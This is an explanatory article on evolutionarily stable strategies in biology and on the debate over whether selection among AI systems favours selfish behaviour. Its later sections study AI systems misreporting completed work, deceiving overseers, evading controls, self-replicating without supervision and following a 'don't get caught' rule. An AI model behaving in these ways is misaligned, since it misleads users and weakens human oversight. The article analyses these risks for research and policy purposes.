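# Evolutionarily stable strategies and which AI behaviours survive competition

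## What makes a strategy evolutionarily stable?

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace by selection once nearly every member of a population follows it. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into general use in biology with *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). It is now the central concept of evolutionary game theory, which studies contests between players who inherit or copy their moves and need not reason about them. Biologists have used it to explain fighting, signalling, parental care and the ratio of sons to daughters. Economists and philosophers apply it to customs and norms, and some writers on AI apply it to competing AI systems.

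Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals that could kill a rival usually do not. In many species of snake, the males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together, but hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. Since the winner of such a fight gains mates or territory, one would expect selection to produce efficient killers. Maynard Smith and Price doubted the explanation accepted in 1973, that restraint protects the species, because selection between whole groups or species works only in special circumstances. If the males of a snake species never bit each other, a single male that did would win its fights and leave more offspring. For restraint to last, it has to benefit the individual animal that shows it.

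In this theory, a strategy is a rule that determines what an animal does in each situation it can meet. The animal doesn't have to choose the rule or understand it. The payoff of a contest is what it adds to the animal's reproductive success, or fitness. Where there are no genes, fitness is the rate at which a strategy spreads by copying, adoption or imitation. A rare strategy invades when it spreads through a population where nearly everyone uses another one.

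The same strategy can do well in one population and badly in another, which makes the problem a game. Water stays the same while a whale adapts to it. In a contest, however, the environment is the evolving population itself, and there may be no obvious best strategy, as *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) explains. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because a strategy's success depends on how common it and its rivals are.

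Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five strategies to see whether restraint could be an advantage, running 2,000 contests for each possible pairing. A win earned 60 points, a serious injury lost 100, and short contests earned a bonus for the time they saved. "Hawk" always fought dangerously. In a population of Hawks, it lost an average of 19.5 points per contest, while "Mouse", which fled at the first dangerous blow, gained 19.5, so Mouse could invade. Hawk could also invade a population of Mice, because it averaged 80 points against them, while they averaged 29 against each other. The strategy that resisted invasion was "Retaliator", which fought harmlessly unless the opponent turned dangerous and then hit back. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, and no other strategy did better against them.

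The same paper contains the exact definition. Write E(S,T) for the average payoff to strategy S when it meets strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every other strategy T, one of these holds:

- S earns more against itself than T earns against it: E(S,S) > E(T,S);
- the two earn the same against S, so that E(S,S) = E(T,S), but S does better than T when the opponent plays T: E(S,T) > E(T,T).

While T is rare, almost every opponent plays S, so a strategy's success depends almost entirely on how it does against S. The other condition is a tie-break for when T does exactly as well as S against S. In that case, T's numbers can drift upwards by luck until T-players begin to meet each other, so S has to do better against T than T does against itself.

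Retaliator is not quite evolutionarily stable. Mouse earns 29 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself, because neither ever starts a dangerous fight. The two also earn the same against Mouse, so Mice can spread by random drift. Once Mice exceed about 7 per cent of the population, the advantage goes to "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally makes a dangerous attack and continues if the opponent does not retaliate. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, note that other researchers soon questioned the numerical result.

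### Hawk and Dove

The standard illustration is a simpler game with only two strategies. Many accounts credit it to the 1973 paper, which is not strictly correct; Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, dates it to 1976. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk attacks and carries on until it wins or suffers an injury. A Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two Doves share the prize. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser pays an injury cost C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are:

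| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Neither pure strategy is stable. In a population of Hawks, everyone loses 3 per contest, so a lone Dove, which loses nothing, spreads. In a population of Doves, everyone earns 2, so a lone Hawk, which earns 4, also spreads. If a share p of opponents play Hawk, a Hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 7p, and a Dove earns 2 − 2p. The two payoffs are equal, at 1.2, when p = V/C = 0.4.

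Playing Hawk at random in 40 per cent of contests is an ESS. Every mixture of Hawk and Dove earns the same 1.2 against it, so everything hangs on the tie-break. For a mutant T that plays Hawk with probability q, the difference E(S,T) − E(T,T) comes to 5(0.4 − q)², which is positive for every q except 0.4 itself. A pure Hawk, for example, loses 3 against its own kind, where the stable mix loses only 1.2 against it. (Some papers report that Hawk-Dove has no ESS when C exceeds V. They mean no pure one.)

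A stable mix of strategies can leave the group worse off than another mix would. The average payoff in a population with Hawk share p is 2 − 5p², which is highest when there are no Hawks and everyone earns 2. Selection lowers the average to 1.2 because Hawks earn more than Doves until they make up 40 per cent of the population. More severe injuries leave everyone better off, because animals play Hawk less often. At C = 40 they do so only a tenth of the time, and the average rises to 1.8.

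Maynard Smith and Price analysed a contest in which neither side can hurt the other and whoever holds out longer wins. No fixed limit on the loss a contestant will accept from waiting is stable, since a mutant that holds out slightly longer beats it. The ESS is to draw the limit x at random, with probability density (1/v)exp(−x/v), where v is the value of the prize. When two contestants follow this rule, their combined loss from waiting averages v, the full value of the prize.

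If the benefit of winning exceeds the harm from injury, pure Hawk is the ESS and restraint disappears. Leimar and McNamara cite newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one of them can inherit the colony. They conclude that the 1973 paper overemphasized the threat of retaliation, and that most fights stay mild mainly because the loser still has a future to protect.

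### Nash equilibrium and stable populations

In game theory, a stable outcome usually means a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. If S is an ESS, two players who both use S are in a Nash equilibrium, because no alternative T earns more against S than S does. But a strategy can form a Nash equilibrium with itself without being an ESS. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two players who both choose A earn 2 each, and any other combination earns them 1 each. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone player who switches to A gains nothing. But that player loses nothing either, and B is not an ESS because A spreads once two A-players meet and earn 2 each.

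A strict Nash equilibrium, where anyone who deviates does worse, is always an ESS. But an ESS need not be strict. In Hawk-Dove, a deviator does as well against the stable mix as the mix does against itself. The mix is still an ESS because it wins the tie-break, doing better against the deviator than the deviator does against itself.

The figure of 40 per cent can mean that every animal plays Hawk in four contests out of ten, or that four animals in ten always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. Strictly, only the first population has an evolutionarily stable *strategy*; theorists describe the second as being in an evolutionarily stable *state*. The distinction matters little with two strategies, because the numbers agree, but it can matter with three. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, studied a game based on bacteria that burst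 to release a toxin. A population of three fixed types spiralled away from its balance point, while simulated agents that each randomised among the same three moves evolved towards it.

### Following the population over time

The ESS condition describes a population that has already settled. For one that has not, the most widely used tool is the replicator equation:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's current average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. Strategies that earn more than the average grow, and those that earn less shrink. For the Hawk-Dove numbers the equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 5p), which is positive below p = 0.4 and negative above it. The share of Hawks therefore rises to 40 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent, and falls to 40 per cent if it starts at 99 per cent. The equation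 gives the direction and speed of change, which the static definition does not. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) note in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that the replicator dynamics always lead back to an ESS after a small disturbance.

The replicator equation doesn't require births and deaths. Suppose each player compares its latest payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule, a form of payoff-biased imitation, also yields the replicator dynamics. Whether strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, the equation treats the game as the only source of differences in growth, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*. If the users of a strategy multiply faster for some unrelated reason,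 the strategy can survive even if it loses the game.

Some games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a draw scores 0. Paper can invade a population of Rock, Scissors can invade Paper, and Rock can invade Scissors. The only remaining candidate is to play each move a third of the time. Rock averages 0 against that mix, the same as the mix averages against itself, so the tie-break requires the mix to do better against Rock than Rock does against itself. Both score 0, so the mix is not an ESS either.

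Adami and colleagues studied a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a loss subtracts twice as much from a player's payoff as a win adds. Under the replicator equation, the population cycles from nearly all Scissors to nearly all Rock to nearly all Paper, and the swings keep growing. In their simulation with 1,024 agents, the cycle ended when strategies died out and only one was left. Chance determines which strategy survives in such a population.

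### Limits of the test

A strategy is stable only against the rivals the analyst has considered. The 40 per cent mix is stable against every other mixture of Hawk and Dove. Suppose, however, that each contest is between an owner, who found the prize first, and an intruder, and that animals are equally often in either role. A mutant plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Against the mix it earns 1.2, like everyone else. Against its own kind it never fights and earns 2 on average, while the mix earns only 0.8 against it. The mutant therefore invades and, once common, is itself an ESS. Everyone then earns 2, the same as in the unstable all-Dove population.

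It is doubtful whether animals follow this convention. Leimar and McNamara report that an early experiment on speckled wood butterflies seemed to confirm it, but that in later observations owners who had left a territory typically came back and retook it. The logical point holds either way. Wellman and colleagues make the same point about simulated agents, noting that any analysis covers a chosen set of strategies, typically only part of what is possible. In repeated games, where a move can depend on everything that happened before, there may be infinitely many possible strategies.

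The test also applies only when mutants are rare and the population is very large. For example, residents might earn 3 against anyone, while mutants earn 2 against residents and 11 against each other. The resident strategy is an ESS because 3 is more than 2. But mutants earn more than residents once they exceed a ninth of the population, so a large enough group arriving together would take over.

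In a small population a single mutant can cross that barrier by luck. The usual model for this is the Moran process. At each step one individual, picked with a probability proportional to its fitness, makes a copy of itself, and the copy replaces another individual picked at random. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, observe that a step can equally be an act of learning, in which someone picks a teacher, with a bias towards the successful, and imitates them. The size of the population never changes, and unless new mutants arrive one strategy ends up with all of it. A mutant that is neither better nor worse than the residents takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. For any other mutant, *Evolutionary Games with Affine Fitness Functions* (2011) gives the probability as

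ρ = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitness of mutants and residents when there are i mutants, the product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1.

When four agents play the game above, with fitness equal to payoff, a lone mutant starts out earning less than the residents but still takes over with probability 0.27, slightly above the 0.25 expected for a neutral mutant. Among 100 agents, its chance is about 0.007, below the neutral 0.01. The result for the larger population therefore agrees with the ESS test in this game, but that is not true in general. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, proved that for any finite population size there are games in which selection opposes a mutant while it is rare but favours its takeover. For finite populations, theorists therefore use a stricter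 definition of stability, under which selection must oppose both a mutant's invasion and its takeover.

Stability also doesn't determine where a population will end up. The game with payoffs of 3 and 11 has two stable strategies, because once the mutant strategy is established, it earns 11 while an individual playing the original strategy would earn 3. Members of a large population that begins with few mutants keep earning 3 each, and the ESS condition gives no reason to expect the better outcome. For traits that vary by degree, Leimar and McNamara list a separate requirement called convergence stability, which means that selection moves the population back towards the strategy after a disturbance. A strategy can resist every invader and still not be convergence stable, and a population that starts near such a strategy moves away from it.

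Selection also cannot spread a strategy that no member of the population uses. In a game where defecting always has a higher payoff than cooperating, a population of pure cooperators stays unchanged under the replicator equation until a defector appears.

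## Does this kind of selection act on AI systems?

The theory of stable strategies applies to AI only if selection acts on AI systems. Most of the debate about whether it does starts from Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. The second premise matters little for AI if the first is wrong.

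### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which involves genes. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble the earlier ones they come from (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example. Browsers had different features, each version built on the one before, and users moved to those that worked better. Internet Explorer died out even though Microsoft had stopped users from removing it, and Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

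Hendrycks expects variation among AI systems because companies, armies and private users will each adapt general models to their own needs, and because a group of differing systems makes fewer mistakes than a single one. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) takes the opposite view of today's models. A model can't vary by itself, and training many models towards the same goal on the same data makes them more alike. But people can supply the variation that models lack. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and compared "parent" models with the "children" that others had made from them. Children often kept the parent's licence, language and task. When one of these traits did change, the change usually followed a typical direction, which is not what random mutation would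 produce. (A licence is not a behaviour, so the study shows that features pass down family trees, not that cunning does.)

Hendrycks considers retention easy to satisfy because developers can copy a model outright, modify it, or train a new one to imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. There is some direct evidence of retention in modified models. According to *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), large models usually keep most of their internal representations through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The resemblance to the original weakens with each round but remains detectable after several.

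Differential fitness covers anything that gets a system copied or kept in use more than others. Accuracy and low cost do this. Hendrycks points out that a system can also gain this advantage by merely appearing useful, or by becoming so built into an organisation's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off.

Hendrycks concludes that natural selection among AIs is assured, and that the only open question is how strong it will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or countries compete hard. But "dominant" is a claim about strength, so the open question is most of the premise. The equation that Hendrycks cites in support makes this plain. George Price published it in 1970, three years before the paper with Maynard Smith:

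w̄Δz̄ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

In this equation, zᵢ is the amount of a trait that variant i has, wᵢ is the number of successors it leaves, and Δzᵢ is the average difference in the trait between the variant and its successors. A bar marks a population average. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term covers every change between one version and the next, including deliberate redesign.

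Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users 20 per cent of the time and leave one successor each, while the other half flatter them 60 per cent of the time and leave three each. If successors are exact copies, average flattery rises from 40 to 50 per cent. If developers also retrain every successor to flatter 20 percentage points less than its parent, the average instead falls from 40 to 30 per cent. In both cases, Lewontin's conditions hold and selection for flattery is equally strong. Whether selection dominates depends on how strong it is relative to the changes developers make between versions.

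### What counts as the population?

In that example it is obvious what an individual is and what a successor is. With real AI systems there are several candidates.

One is the set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a company runs a million identical copies of one model, they all count as a single variant. New variants appear when someone trains or fine-tunes a model. Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so the population of those models is small and luck matters a good deal, as it does in the Moran process.

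Another candidate is everything people add to a model to make an agent, such as instructions, stored memories and tools. These are easy to change and pass on, so a habit can spread among agents that all run on the same weights. They may also be short-lived. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites the technologist Eric Drexler's point that one "system" may consist of dozens of models, called up for a brief task, with no lasting entity that coordinates them.

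A third possibility is that selection acts on firms, because those that use AI well can outgrow those that don't, and rivals imitate them. A trait can do well at one of these levels and badly at another. For example, if instructions that lead an agent to overcharge customers raise profits, other firms may copy them, while the model's developer may train the next version not to follow them. Assigning payoffs in a game between AI agents therefore involves choosing a level.

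Ordinary training differs from selection between competing variants. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single model to reduce its error on a training objective. It strongly influences how models behave, but it resembles the growth of one animal more than the evolution of a species. Selection between variants comes afterwards, when developers keep or drop a model, users adopt it and regulators allow or ban it. A model may therefore have a bad habit because training rewarded it, even if that habit never displaced a rival.

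Competition leads to selection only when its results affect which programs people copy or replace. Two trading programs might compete every day without any selection between them if their owners keep both running, unchanged, whatever they earn.

### The objection from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich grant that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are so undemanding that little follows from meeting them. They use a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a textbook case, offspring inherit from a few parents and differ from them in small ways, and designs improve gradually. AI engineers make large changes on purpose, sometimes start again from scratch, and borrow features from unrelated systems, which tangles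 the lines of descent. Some of this happens in nature too (bacteria exchange genes across species), but Boudry and Friederich think that selection has less influence as it becomes more common.

They give the most weight to who does the selecting. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became gentle and obedient. This process had variation, retention and differential fitness, yet it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not come from GPT-4 competing in the wild with other language models.

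Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, because the result of selection depends on what the breeder wants. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also accuse Hendrycks of using the minimal sense of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to show that it applies to AI, and the blind sense to conclude that it will make AI selfish.

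Hendrycks had defended this usage in an appendix, arguing that people nominally in control often have little real choice because they must pick whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, a company that selects the AI most likely to beat its rivals is carrying out natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

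The aviation example is only partly reassuring. Plane crashes are public, so passengers and regulators can punish the airline, but a user may never learn that an AI system gave a convincing wrong answer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is unusually opaque, but note that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about DNA, with occasional accidents such as potato varieties that turned poisonous. However, breeders could directly observe bad behaviour, such as a dog biting people.

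An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't address AIs that become deceptive in some other way, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does.

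They do agree with Hendrycks that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous in one case, where the systems have "gone feral", meaning that they copy themselves with some variation and without human supervision, and compete for computing power and money. Even then, they add, highly intelligent systems might plan their own development and escape blind selection too.

### The call for a formal model

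The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in April 2023, that Hendrycks's argument had no formal model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen noted that biology and economics have many such models and asked for one with two features. First, it should include the fact that people, at least early on, copy and recommend AIs that please them. Some people may want a ruthless assistant, but most employers don't look for ruthless staff. Second, it should allow people to deal with AIs through principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results. In standard theory, such a contract can give a risk-neutral agent full incentive to do what the principal wants, while a risk-averse agent shirks to some extent. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would itself be selection.

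Modellers have since begun to fill the gap. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models evolution as a directed walk along an infinite tree of possible programs, rather than biology's random walk between designs, because an AI that designs its successor doesn't depend on random mutations. It also notes that humans will at first decide which lineages receive computing power. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares selection among existing variants with "Lamarckian" evolution, in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned, and with a third kind in which agents choose where to direct the search for improvements. It treats performance as the AI equivalent of biological fitness, though the two can differ in the case Cowen raises about pleasing people.

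### The 2026 exchange

The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by evolutionary biologist Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They distinguish a breeder scenario (domesticated selection), in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario (feral selection), in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem conditions, they write, even very simple self-copying programs reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage.

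They are much less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders will stay in control. Farmers selected cattle and crops for traits that did not affect whether people could control them, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026), a statement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control will also select most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For this reason, the recommendation the institute reports is "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction.

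Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) and submitted a condensed version to PNAS as a commentary. He argues that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs have not become harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves. He is more convincing on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agents and keeps promising versions. Boudry counts this supposed example of evolution escaping human control as breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce offspring.

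The two sides also disagree about models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues argue that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape what spreads there, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and an attacker for offensive skill. Boudry replies that thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced the many kinds of dog, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type. The argument about varied tastes applies to traits that only some selectors want. AIs could still converge on a trait that helps them spread under nearly every selector, and looking useful may be one.

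In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They wrote that this was not yet evolution, but that it made a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. They thought the stakes were high enough to justify regulation before there was proof of danger.

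In his later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AIs by their behaviour alone, as breeders did. He rejects the appeal to precaution, arguing that excessive caution also does harm. His examples are opposition to nuclear power, which led to early deaths from air pollution, and opposition to genetically modified crops, which led to blindness and stunted growth. He also denies that language models really deceive, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether its deception works. This claim looks too strong. If users rate a model more highly when it misleads them, and its developer uses those ratings to decide what to keep, the model's spread does depend on whether its deception works.

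A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, pointed out that regulators can't enforce a distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They proposed to check an AI system, including the tools and software around the model, for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new instances;
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
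- something changes them, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification;
- rewards, market success or evasion of controls favour some versions over others;
- it can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser or cloud account.

Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's lineage. They could not release agents that acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision.

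### What would settle the dispute

Boudry and his PNAS opponents agree that breeding and blind selection can each satisfy Lewontin's conditions but lead to different results, that feral selection among AIs would be dangerous, and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. Boudry expects defenders, helped by domesticated AIs, to contain feral ones as antivirus companies contain computer viruses. Hendrycks's view differs more from theirs, because he thinks ordinary competition between firms is enough to make selection among AIs dangerous.

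How close feral selection is depends on whether AI systems can copy themselves outside human control, survive attempts to remove them, and pass on changes that affect how well their copies spread. The replication experiments test only the copying. Whether breeding will keep working depends on whether selecting for ability also makes systems harder to control, and on whether developers who select against deception get honest systems or better-hidden deception. The kind of lineage records Rana and Singh want would help by showing how much of a trait's spread came from copying and how much from redesign, the two terms of Price's equation.

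### Who sets the payoffs

In an ESS analysis, the payoffs depend on who controls copying. In feral selection nobody sets them, and a system's fitness is its ability to obtain computing power and avoid deletion. In domesticated selection, the payoffs depend on what developers and buyers reward and what they can check. Hendrycks observes that people who train an AI to tell the truth actually reward it for saying what they believe to be true.

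In an invented example, a "Candid" assistant completes seven of every ten jobs and admits to three failures, while a "Bluffer" completes five but reports nine as done. If buyers copy assistants according to reported successes, Bluffer scores 9 and Candid 7, whatever the rest of the population does, so Bluffer is the ESS. If buyers instead verify every job, Candid scores 7 and Bluffer 5, so Candid is the ESS.

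Most buyers will be in between. If they check a share c of jobs and cancel the credit for each false claim they find, Bluffer earns 9 − 4c and keeps its advantage until they check half of all jobs. If they also deduct three points per false claim, Bluffer earns 9 − 16c, and Candid becomes the ESS once they check more than one job in eight.

Now suppose buyers adjust to experience, so that the share of jobs they check equals the share of assistants that bluff. With the three-point penalty, Bluffers spread when they make up less than an eighth of the population and decline when they make up more. The population settles into a stable mixture, as in Hawk-Dove, and bluffing never disappears because buyers check less as it becomes rarer.

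## Which strategies and values does the theory say would survive?

Hendrycks's second premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. In support, Hendrycks cites Maynard Smith's point that agents reliably evolve to exploit generosity, even where everyone would gain from general cooperation, and concludes that "complete altruism is evolutionarily unstable". This is correct, but it is not enough to support the premise, because a population can fall well short of complete altruism without being selfish.

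Part of the support for the premise that selection favours selfish AIs comes from Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish". He counts behaviour as selfish if it spreads the agent's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless is selfish in this sense, even if it has no idea what a human is. An appendix adds that AIs which help other AIs but not humans often count too. "Selfish" then comes close to meaning "favoured by selection", so the premise can hardly be false. The narrower claim that the AIs which spread will do so at people's expense is more worth testing.

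### The donation game

In the donation game, each of two players can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3, two helpers earn 2 each and two defectors, who don't help, earn nothing. A defector who meets a helper earns 3, and the helper loses 1. This is a social dilemma because each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both help than if both defect. If players meet only once, defection is the ESS, because a lone defector can invade a population of unconditional helpers and no helper can invade a population of defectors.

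Now suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. "Tit-for-tat", which the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous, helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2/(1 − w) in total. A constant defector takes 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists constant defection when 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit. With w = 0.9, or ten rounds on average, the totals are:

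| Payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against constant helper | against constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Constant helper | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 30 | 0 |

Constant defection also resists tit-for-tat, because a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 to every defector it meets, while defectors break even with each other. But in this example, tit-for-tat only needs to make up more than an eighteenth of the population to earn more than constant defection.

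Even so, tit-for-tat is not an ESS. Constant helpers earn the same as tit-for-tat, both against tit-for-tat and against each other, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they exceed about 63 per cent of the population, a constant defector averages more than 20 and invades. Tit-for-tat is only *neutrally stable*, meaning some mutants can equal it but none can beat it. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy can be more than neutrally stable. The difficulty is that a mutant can behave just like the residents in every situation that arises and differ only in situations that never do. Constant defection has the same weakness, because a player who defects first but would return help if anyone offered it does just as well among defectors.

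Mistakes can break these ties because they make every situation arise occasionally. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition, but tit-for-tat does not. After a partner defects by mistake, retaliating leads to alternating defections and earns the player about 11 over the remaining rounds, while overlooking the mistake earns 20.

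In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulated this game, with one point added to every payoff, among 20 players who imitated successful players. The population spent much of its time drifting between tit-for-tat and constant helping, with everyone cooperating, until there were enough constant helpers for defectors to exploit. García and Traulsen also warn that the usual set of three strategies overstates cooperation, because two of the three are cooperative. When they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell somewhat but still evolved.

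Selection works against unconditional generosity. In repeated interactions, however, it can favour either conditional cooperation or defection, depending on chance, the population's initial mix of strategies and how long relationships last.

### Cooperation that leaves humans out

Hendrycks accepts that cooperation can evolve, but argues that the mechanisms behind it would work among AIs without extending to people. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of benefit to help a person. If the person's help in return is worth 3 units, cooperation benefits the AI as long as the probability of another interaction is above 1/3. If the help is worth 1.05 units, the probability must exceed 0.95, and if it is worth less than 1, cooperation doesn't benefit the AI however often they interact. Hendrycks compares humans in that position to ravens,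 with which people rarely cooperate.

Kin selection favours helping when r > c/b, where c is the cost, b the benefit and r the relatedness of helper and recipient. (Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his argument that kin selection would not help people needs only a low r between AIs and humans.) *Evolution of Cooperation* points out that r need not involve genes and can be the share of interactions that pair like with like. Copies of one model that work mostly with each other would have an r close to 1, so selection would favour almost any help whose benefit exceeded its cost. Hendrycks thinks group selection would not help people either, because groups of AIs would do better without humans who contributed nothing.

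The point about reciprocity depends on Hendrycks's first premise. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they control the most valuable benefit an AI lineage can receive, even if they are bad at the tasks the AI does. Human help becomes worthless only if people lose that control, or if competition leaves them no real choice about how to use it. The point about kin selection is harder to dismiss, because copies that favour each other could spread even under domesticated selection if, for example, developers kept the teams of agents with the best joint results.

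Hendrycks also doubts that greater intelligence will make AIs kinder to people. For that to happen, moral truths would have to be discoverable through reason and good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them.

### "Don't get caught" and "never break the law"

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents rules of different strictness. He argues that agents told "don't get caught breaking the law" would generally outperform agents told "never break the law" because they have more options.

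Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 10, detection brings a fine of 100, and obeying earns 0. If the probability of detection is 5 per cent, breaking the rule earns 10 − 5 = 5 on average. At 20 per cent, it earns 10 − 20 = −10. An opportunist that calculates correctly breaks the rule in the first case and obeys it in the second. A strictly honest agent always obeys, so the opportunist earns more on average only in the first case.

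If the two kinds of opportunity are equally common, the opportunist averages 2.5 and takes over. If every opportunity carries a 20 per cent risk, the opportunist always obeys, earns the same as the honest agent and can drift in, just as constant helpers can drift into a tit-for-tat population. Because the opportunist never does worse than the honest agent, strict honesty is at best neutrally stable. Nobody would notice the drift while enforcement stayed strict, but a population that had filled up with opportunists would start breaking rules as soon as enforcement slackened.

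This result assumes that the opportunist calculates correctly, that calculating doesn't reduce its payoff, and that nobody can tell the two agents apart. Suppose half the opportunities are of each kind. If the opportunist mistakes more than half of the 20 per cent risks for 5 per cent ones, it earns less than the honest agent. Honesty also wins if working out the odds reduces the opportunist's payoff by more than 2.5 per opportunity, or by any amount if every opportunity is a bad bet. This is weak protection against a capable AI, which may estimate the odds with little effort. Customers might offer better protection if they could see which agent had a binding commitment and preferred it. If that preference adds more than 2.5 per opportunity to the committed agent's payoff, opportunists cannot invade.

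### Values that others can see

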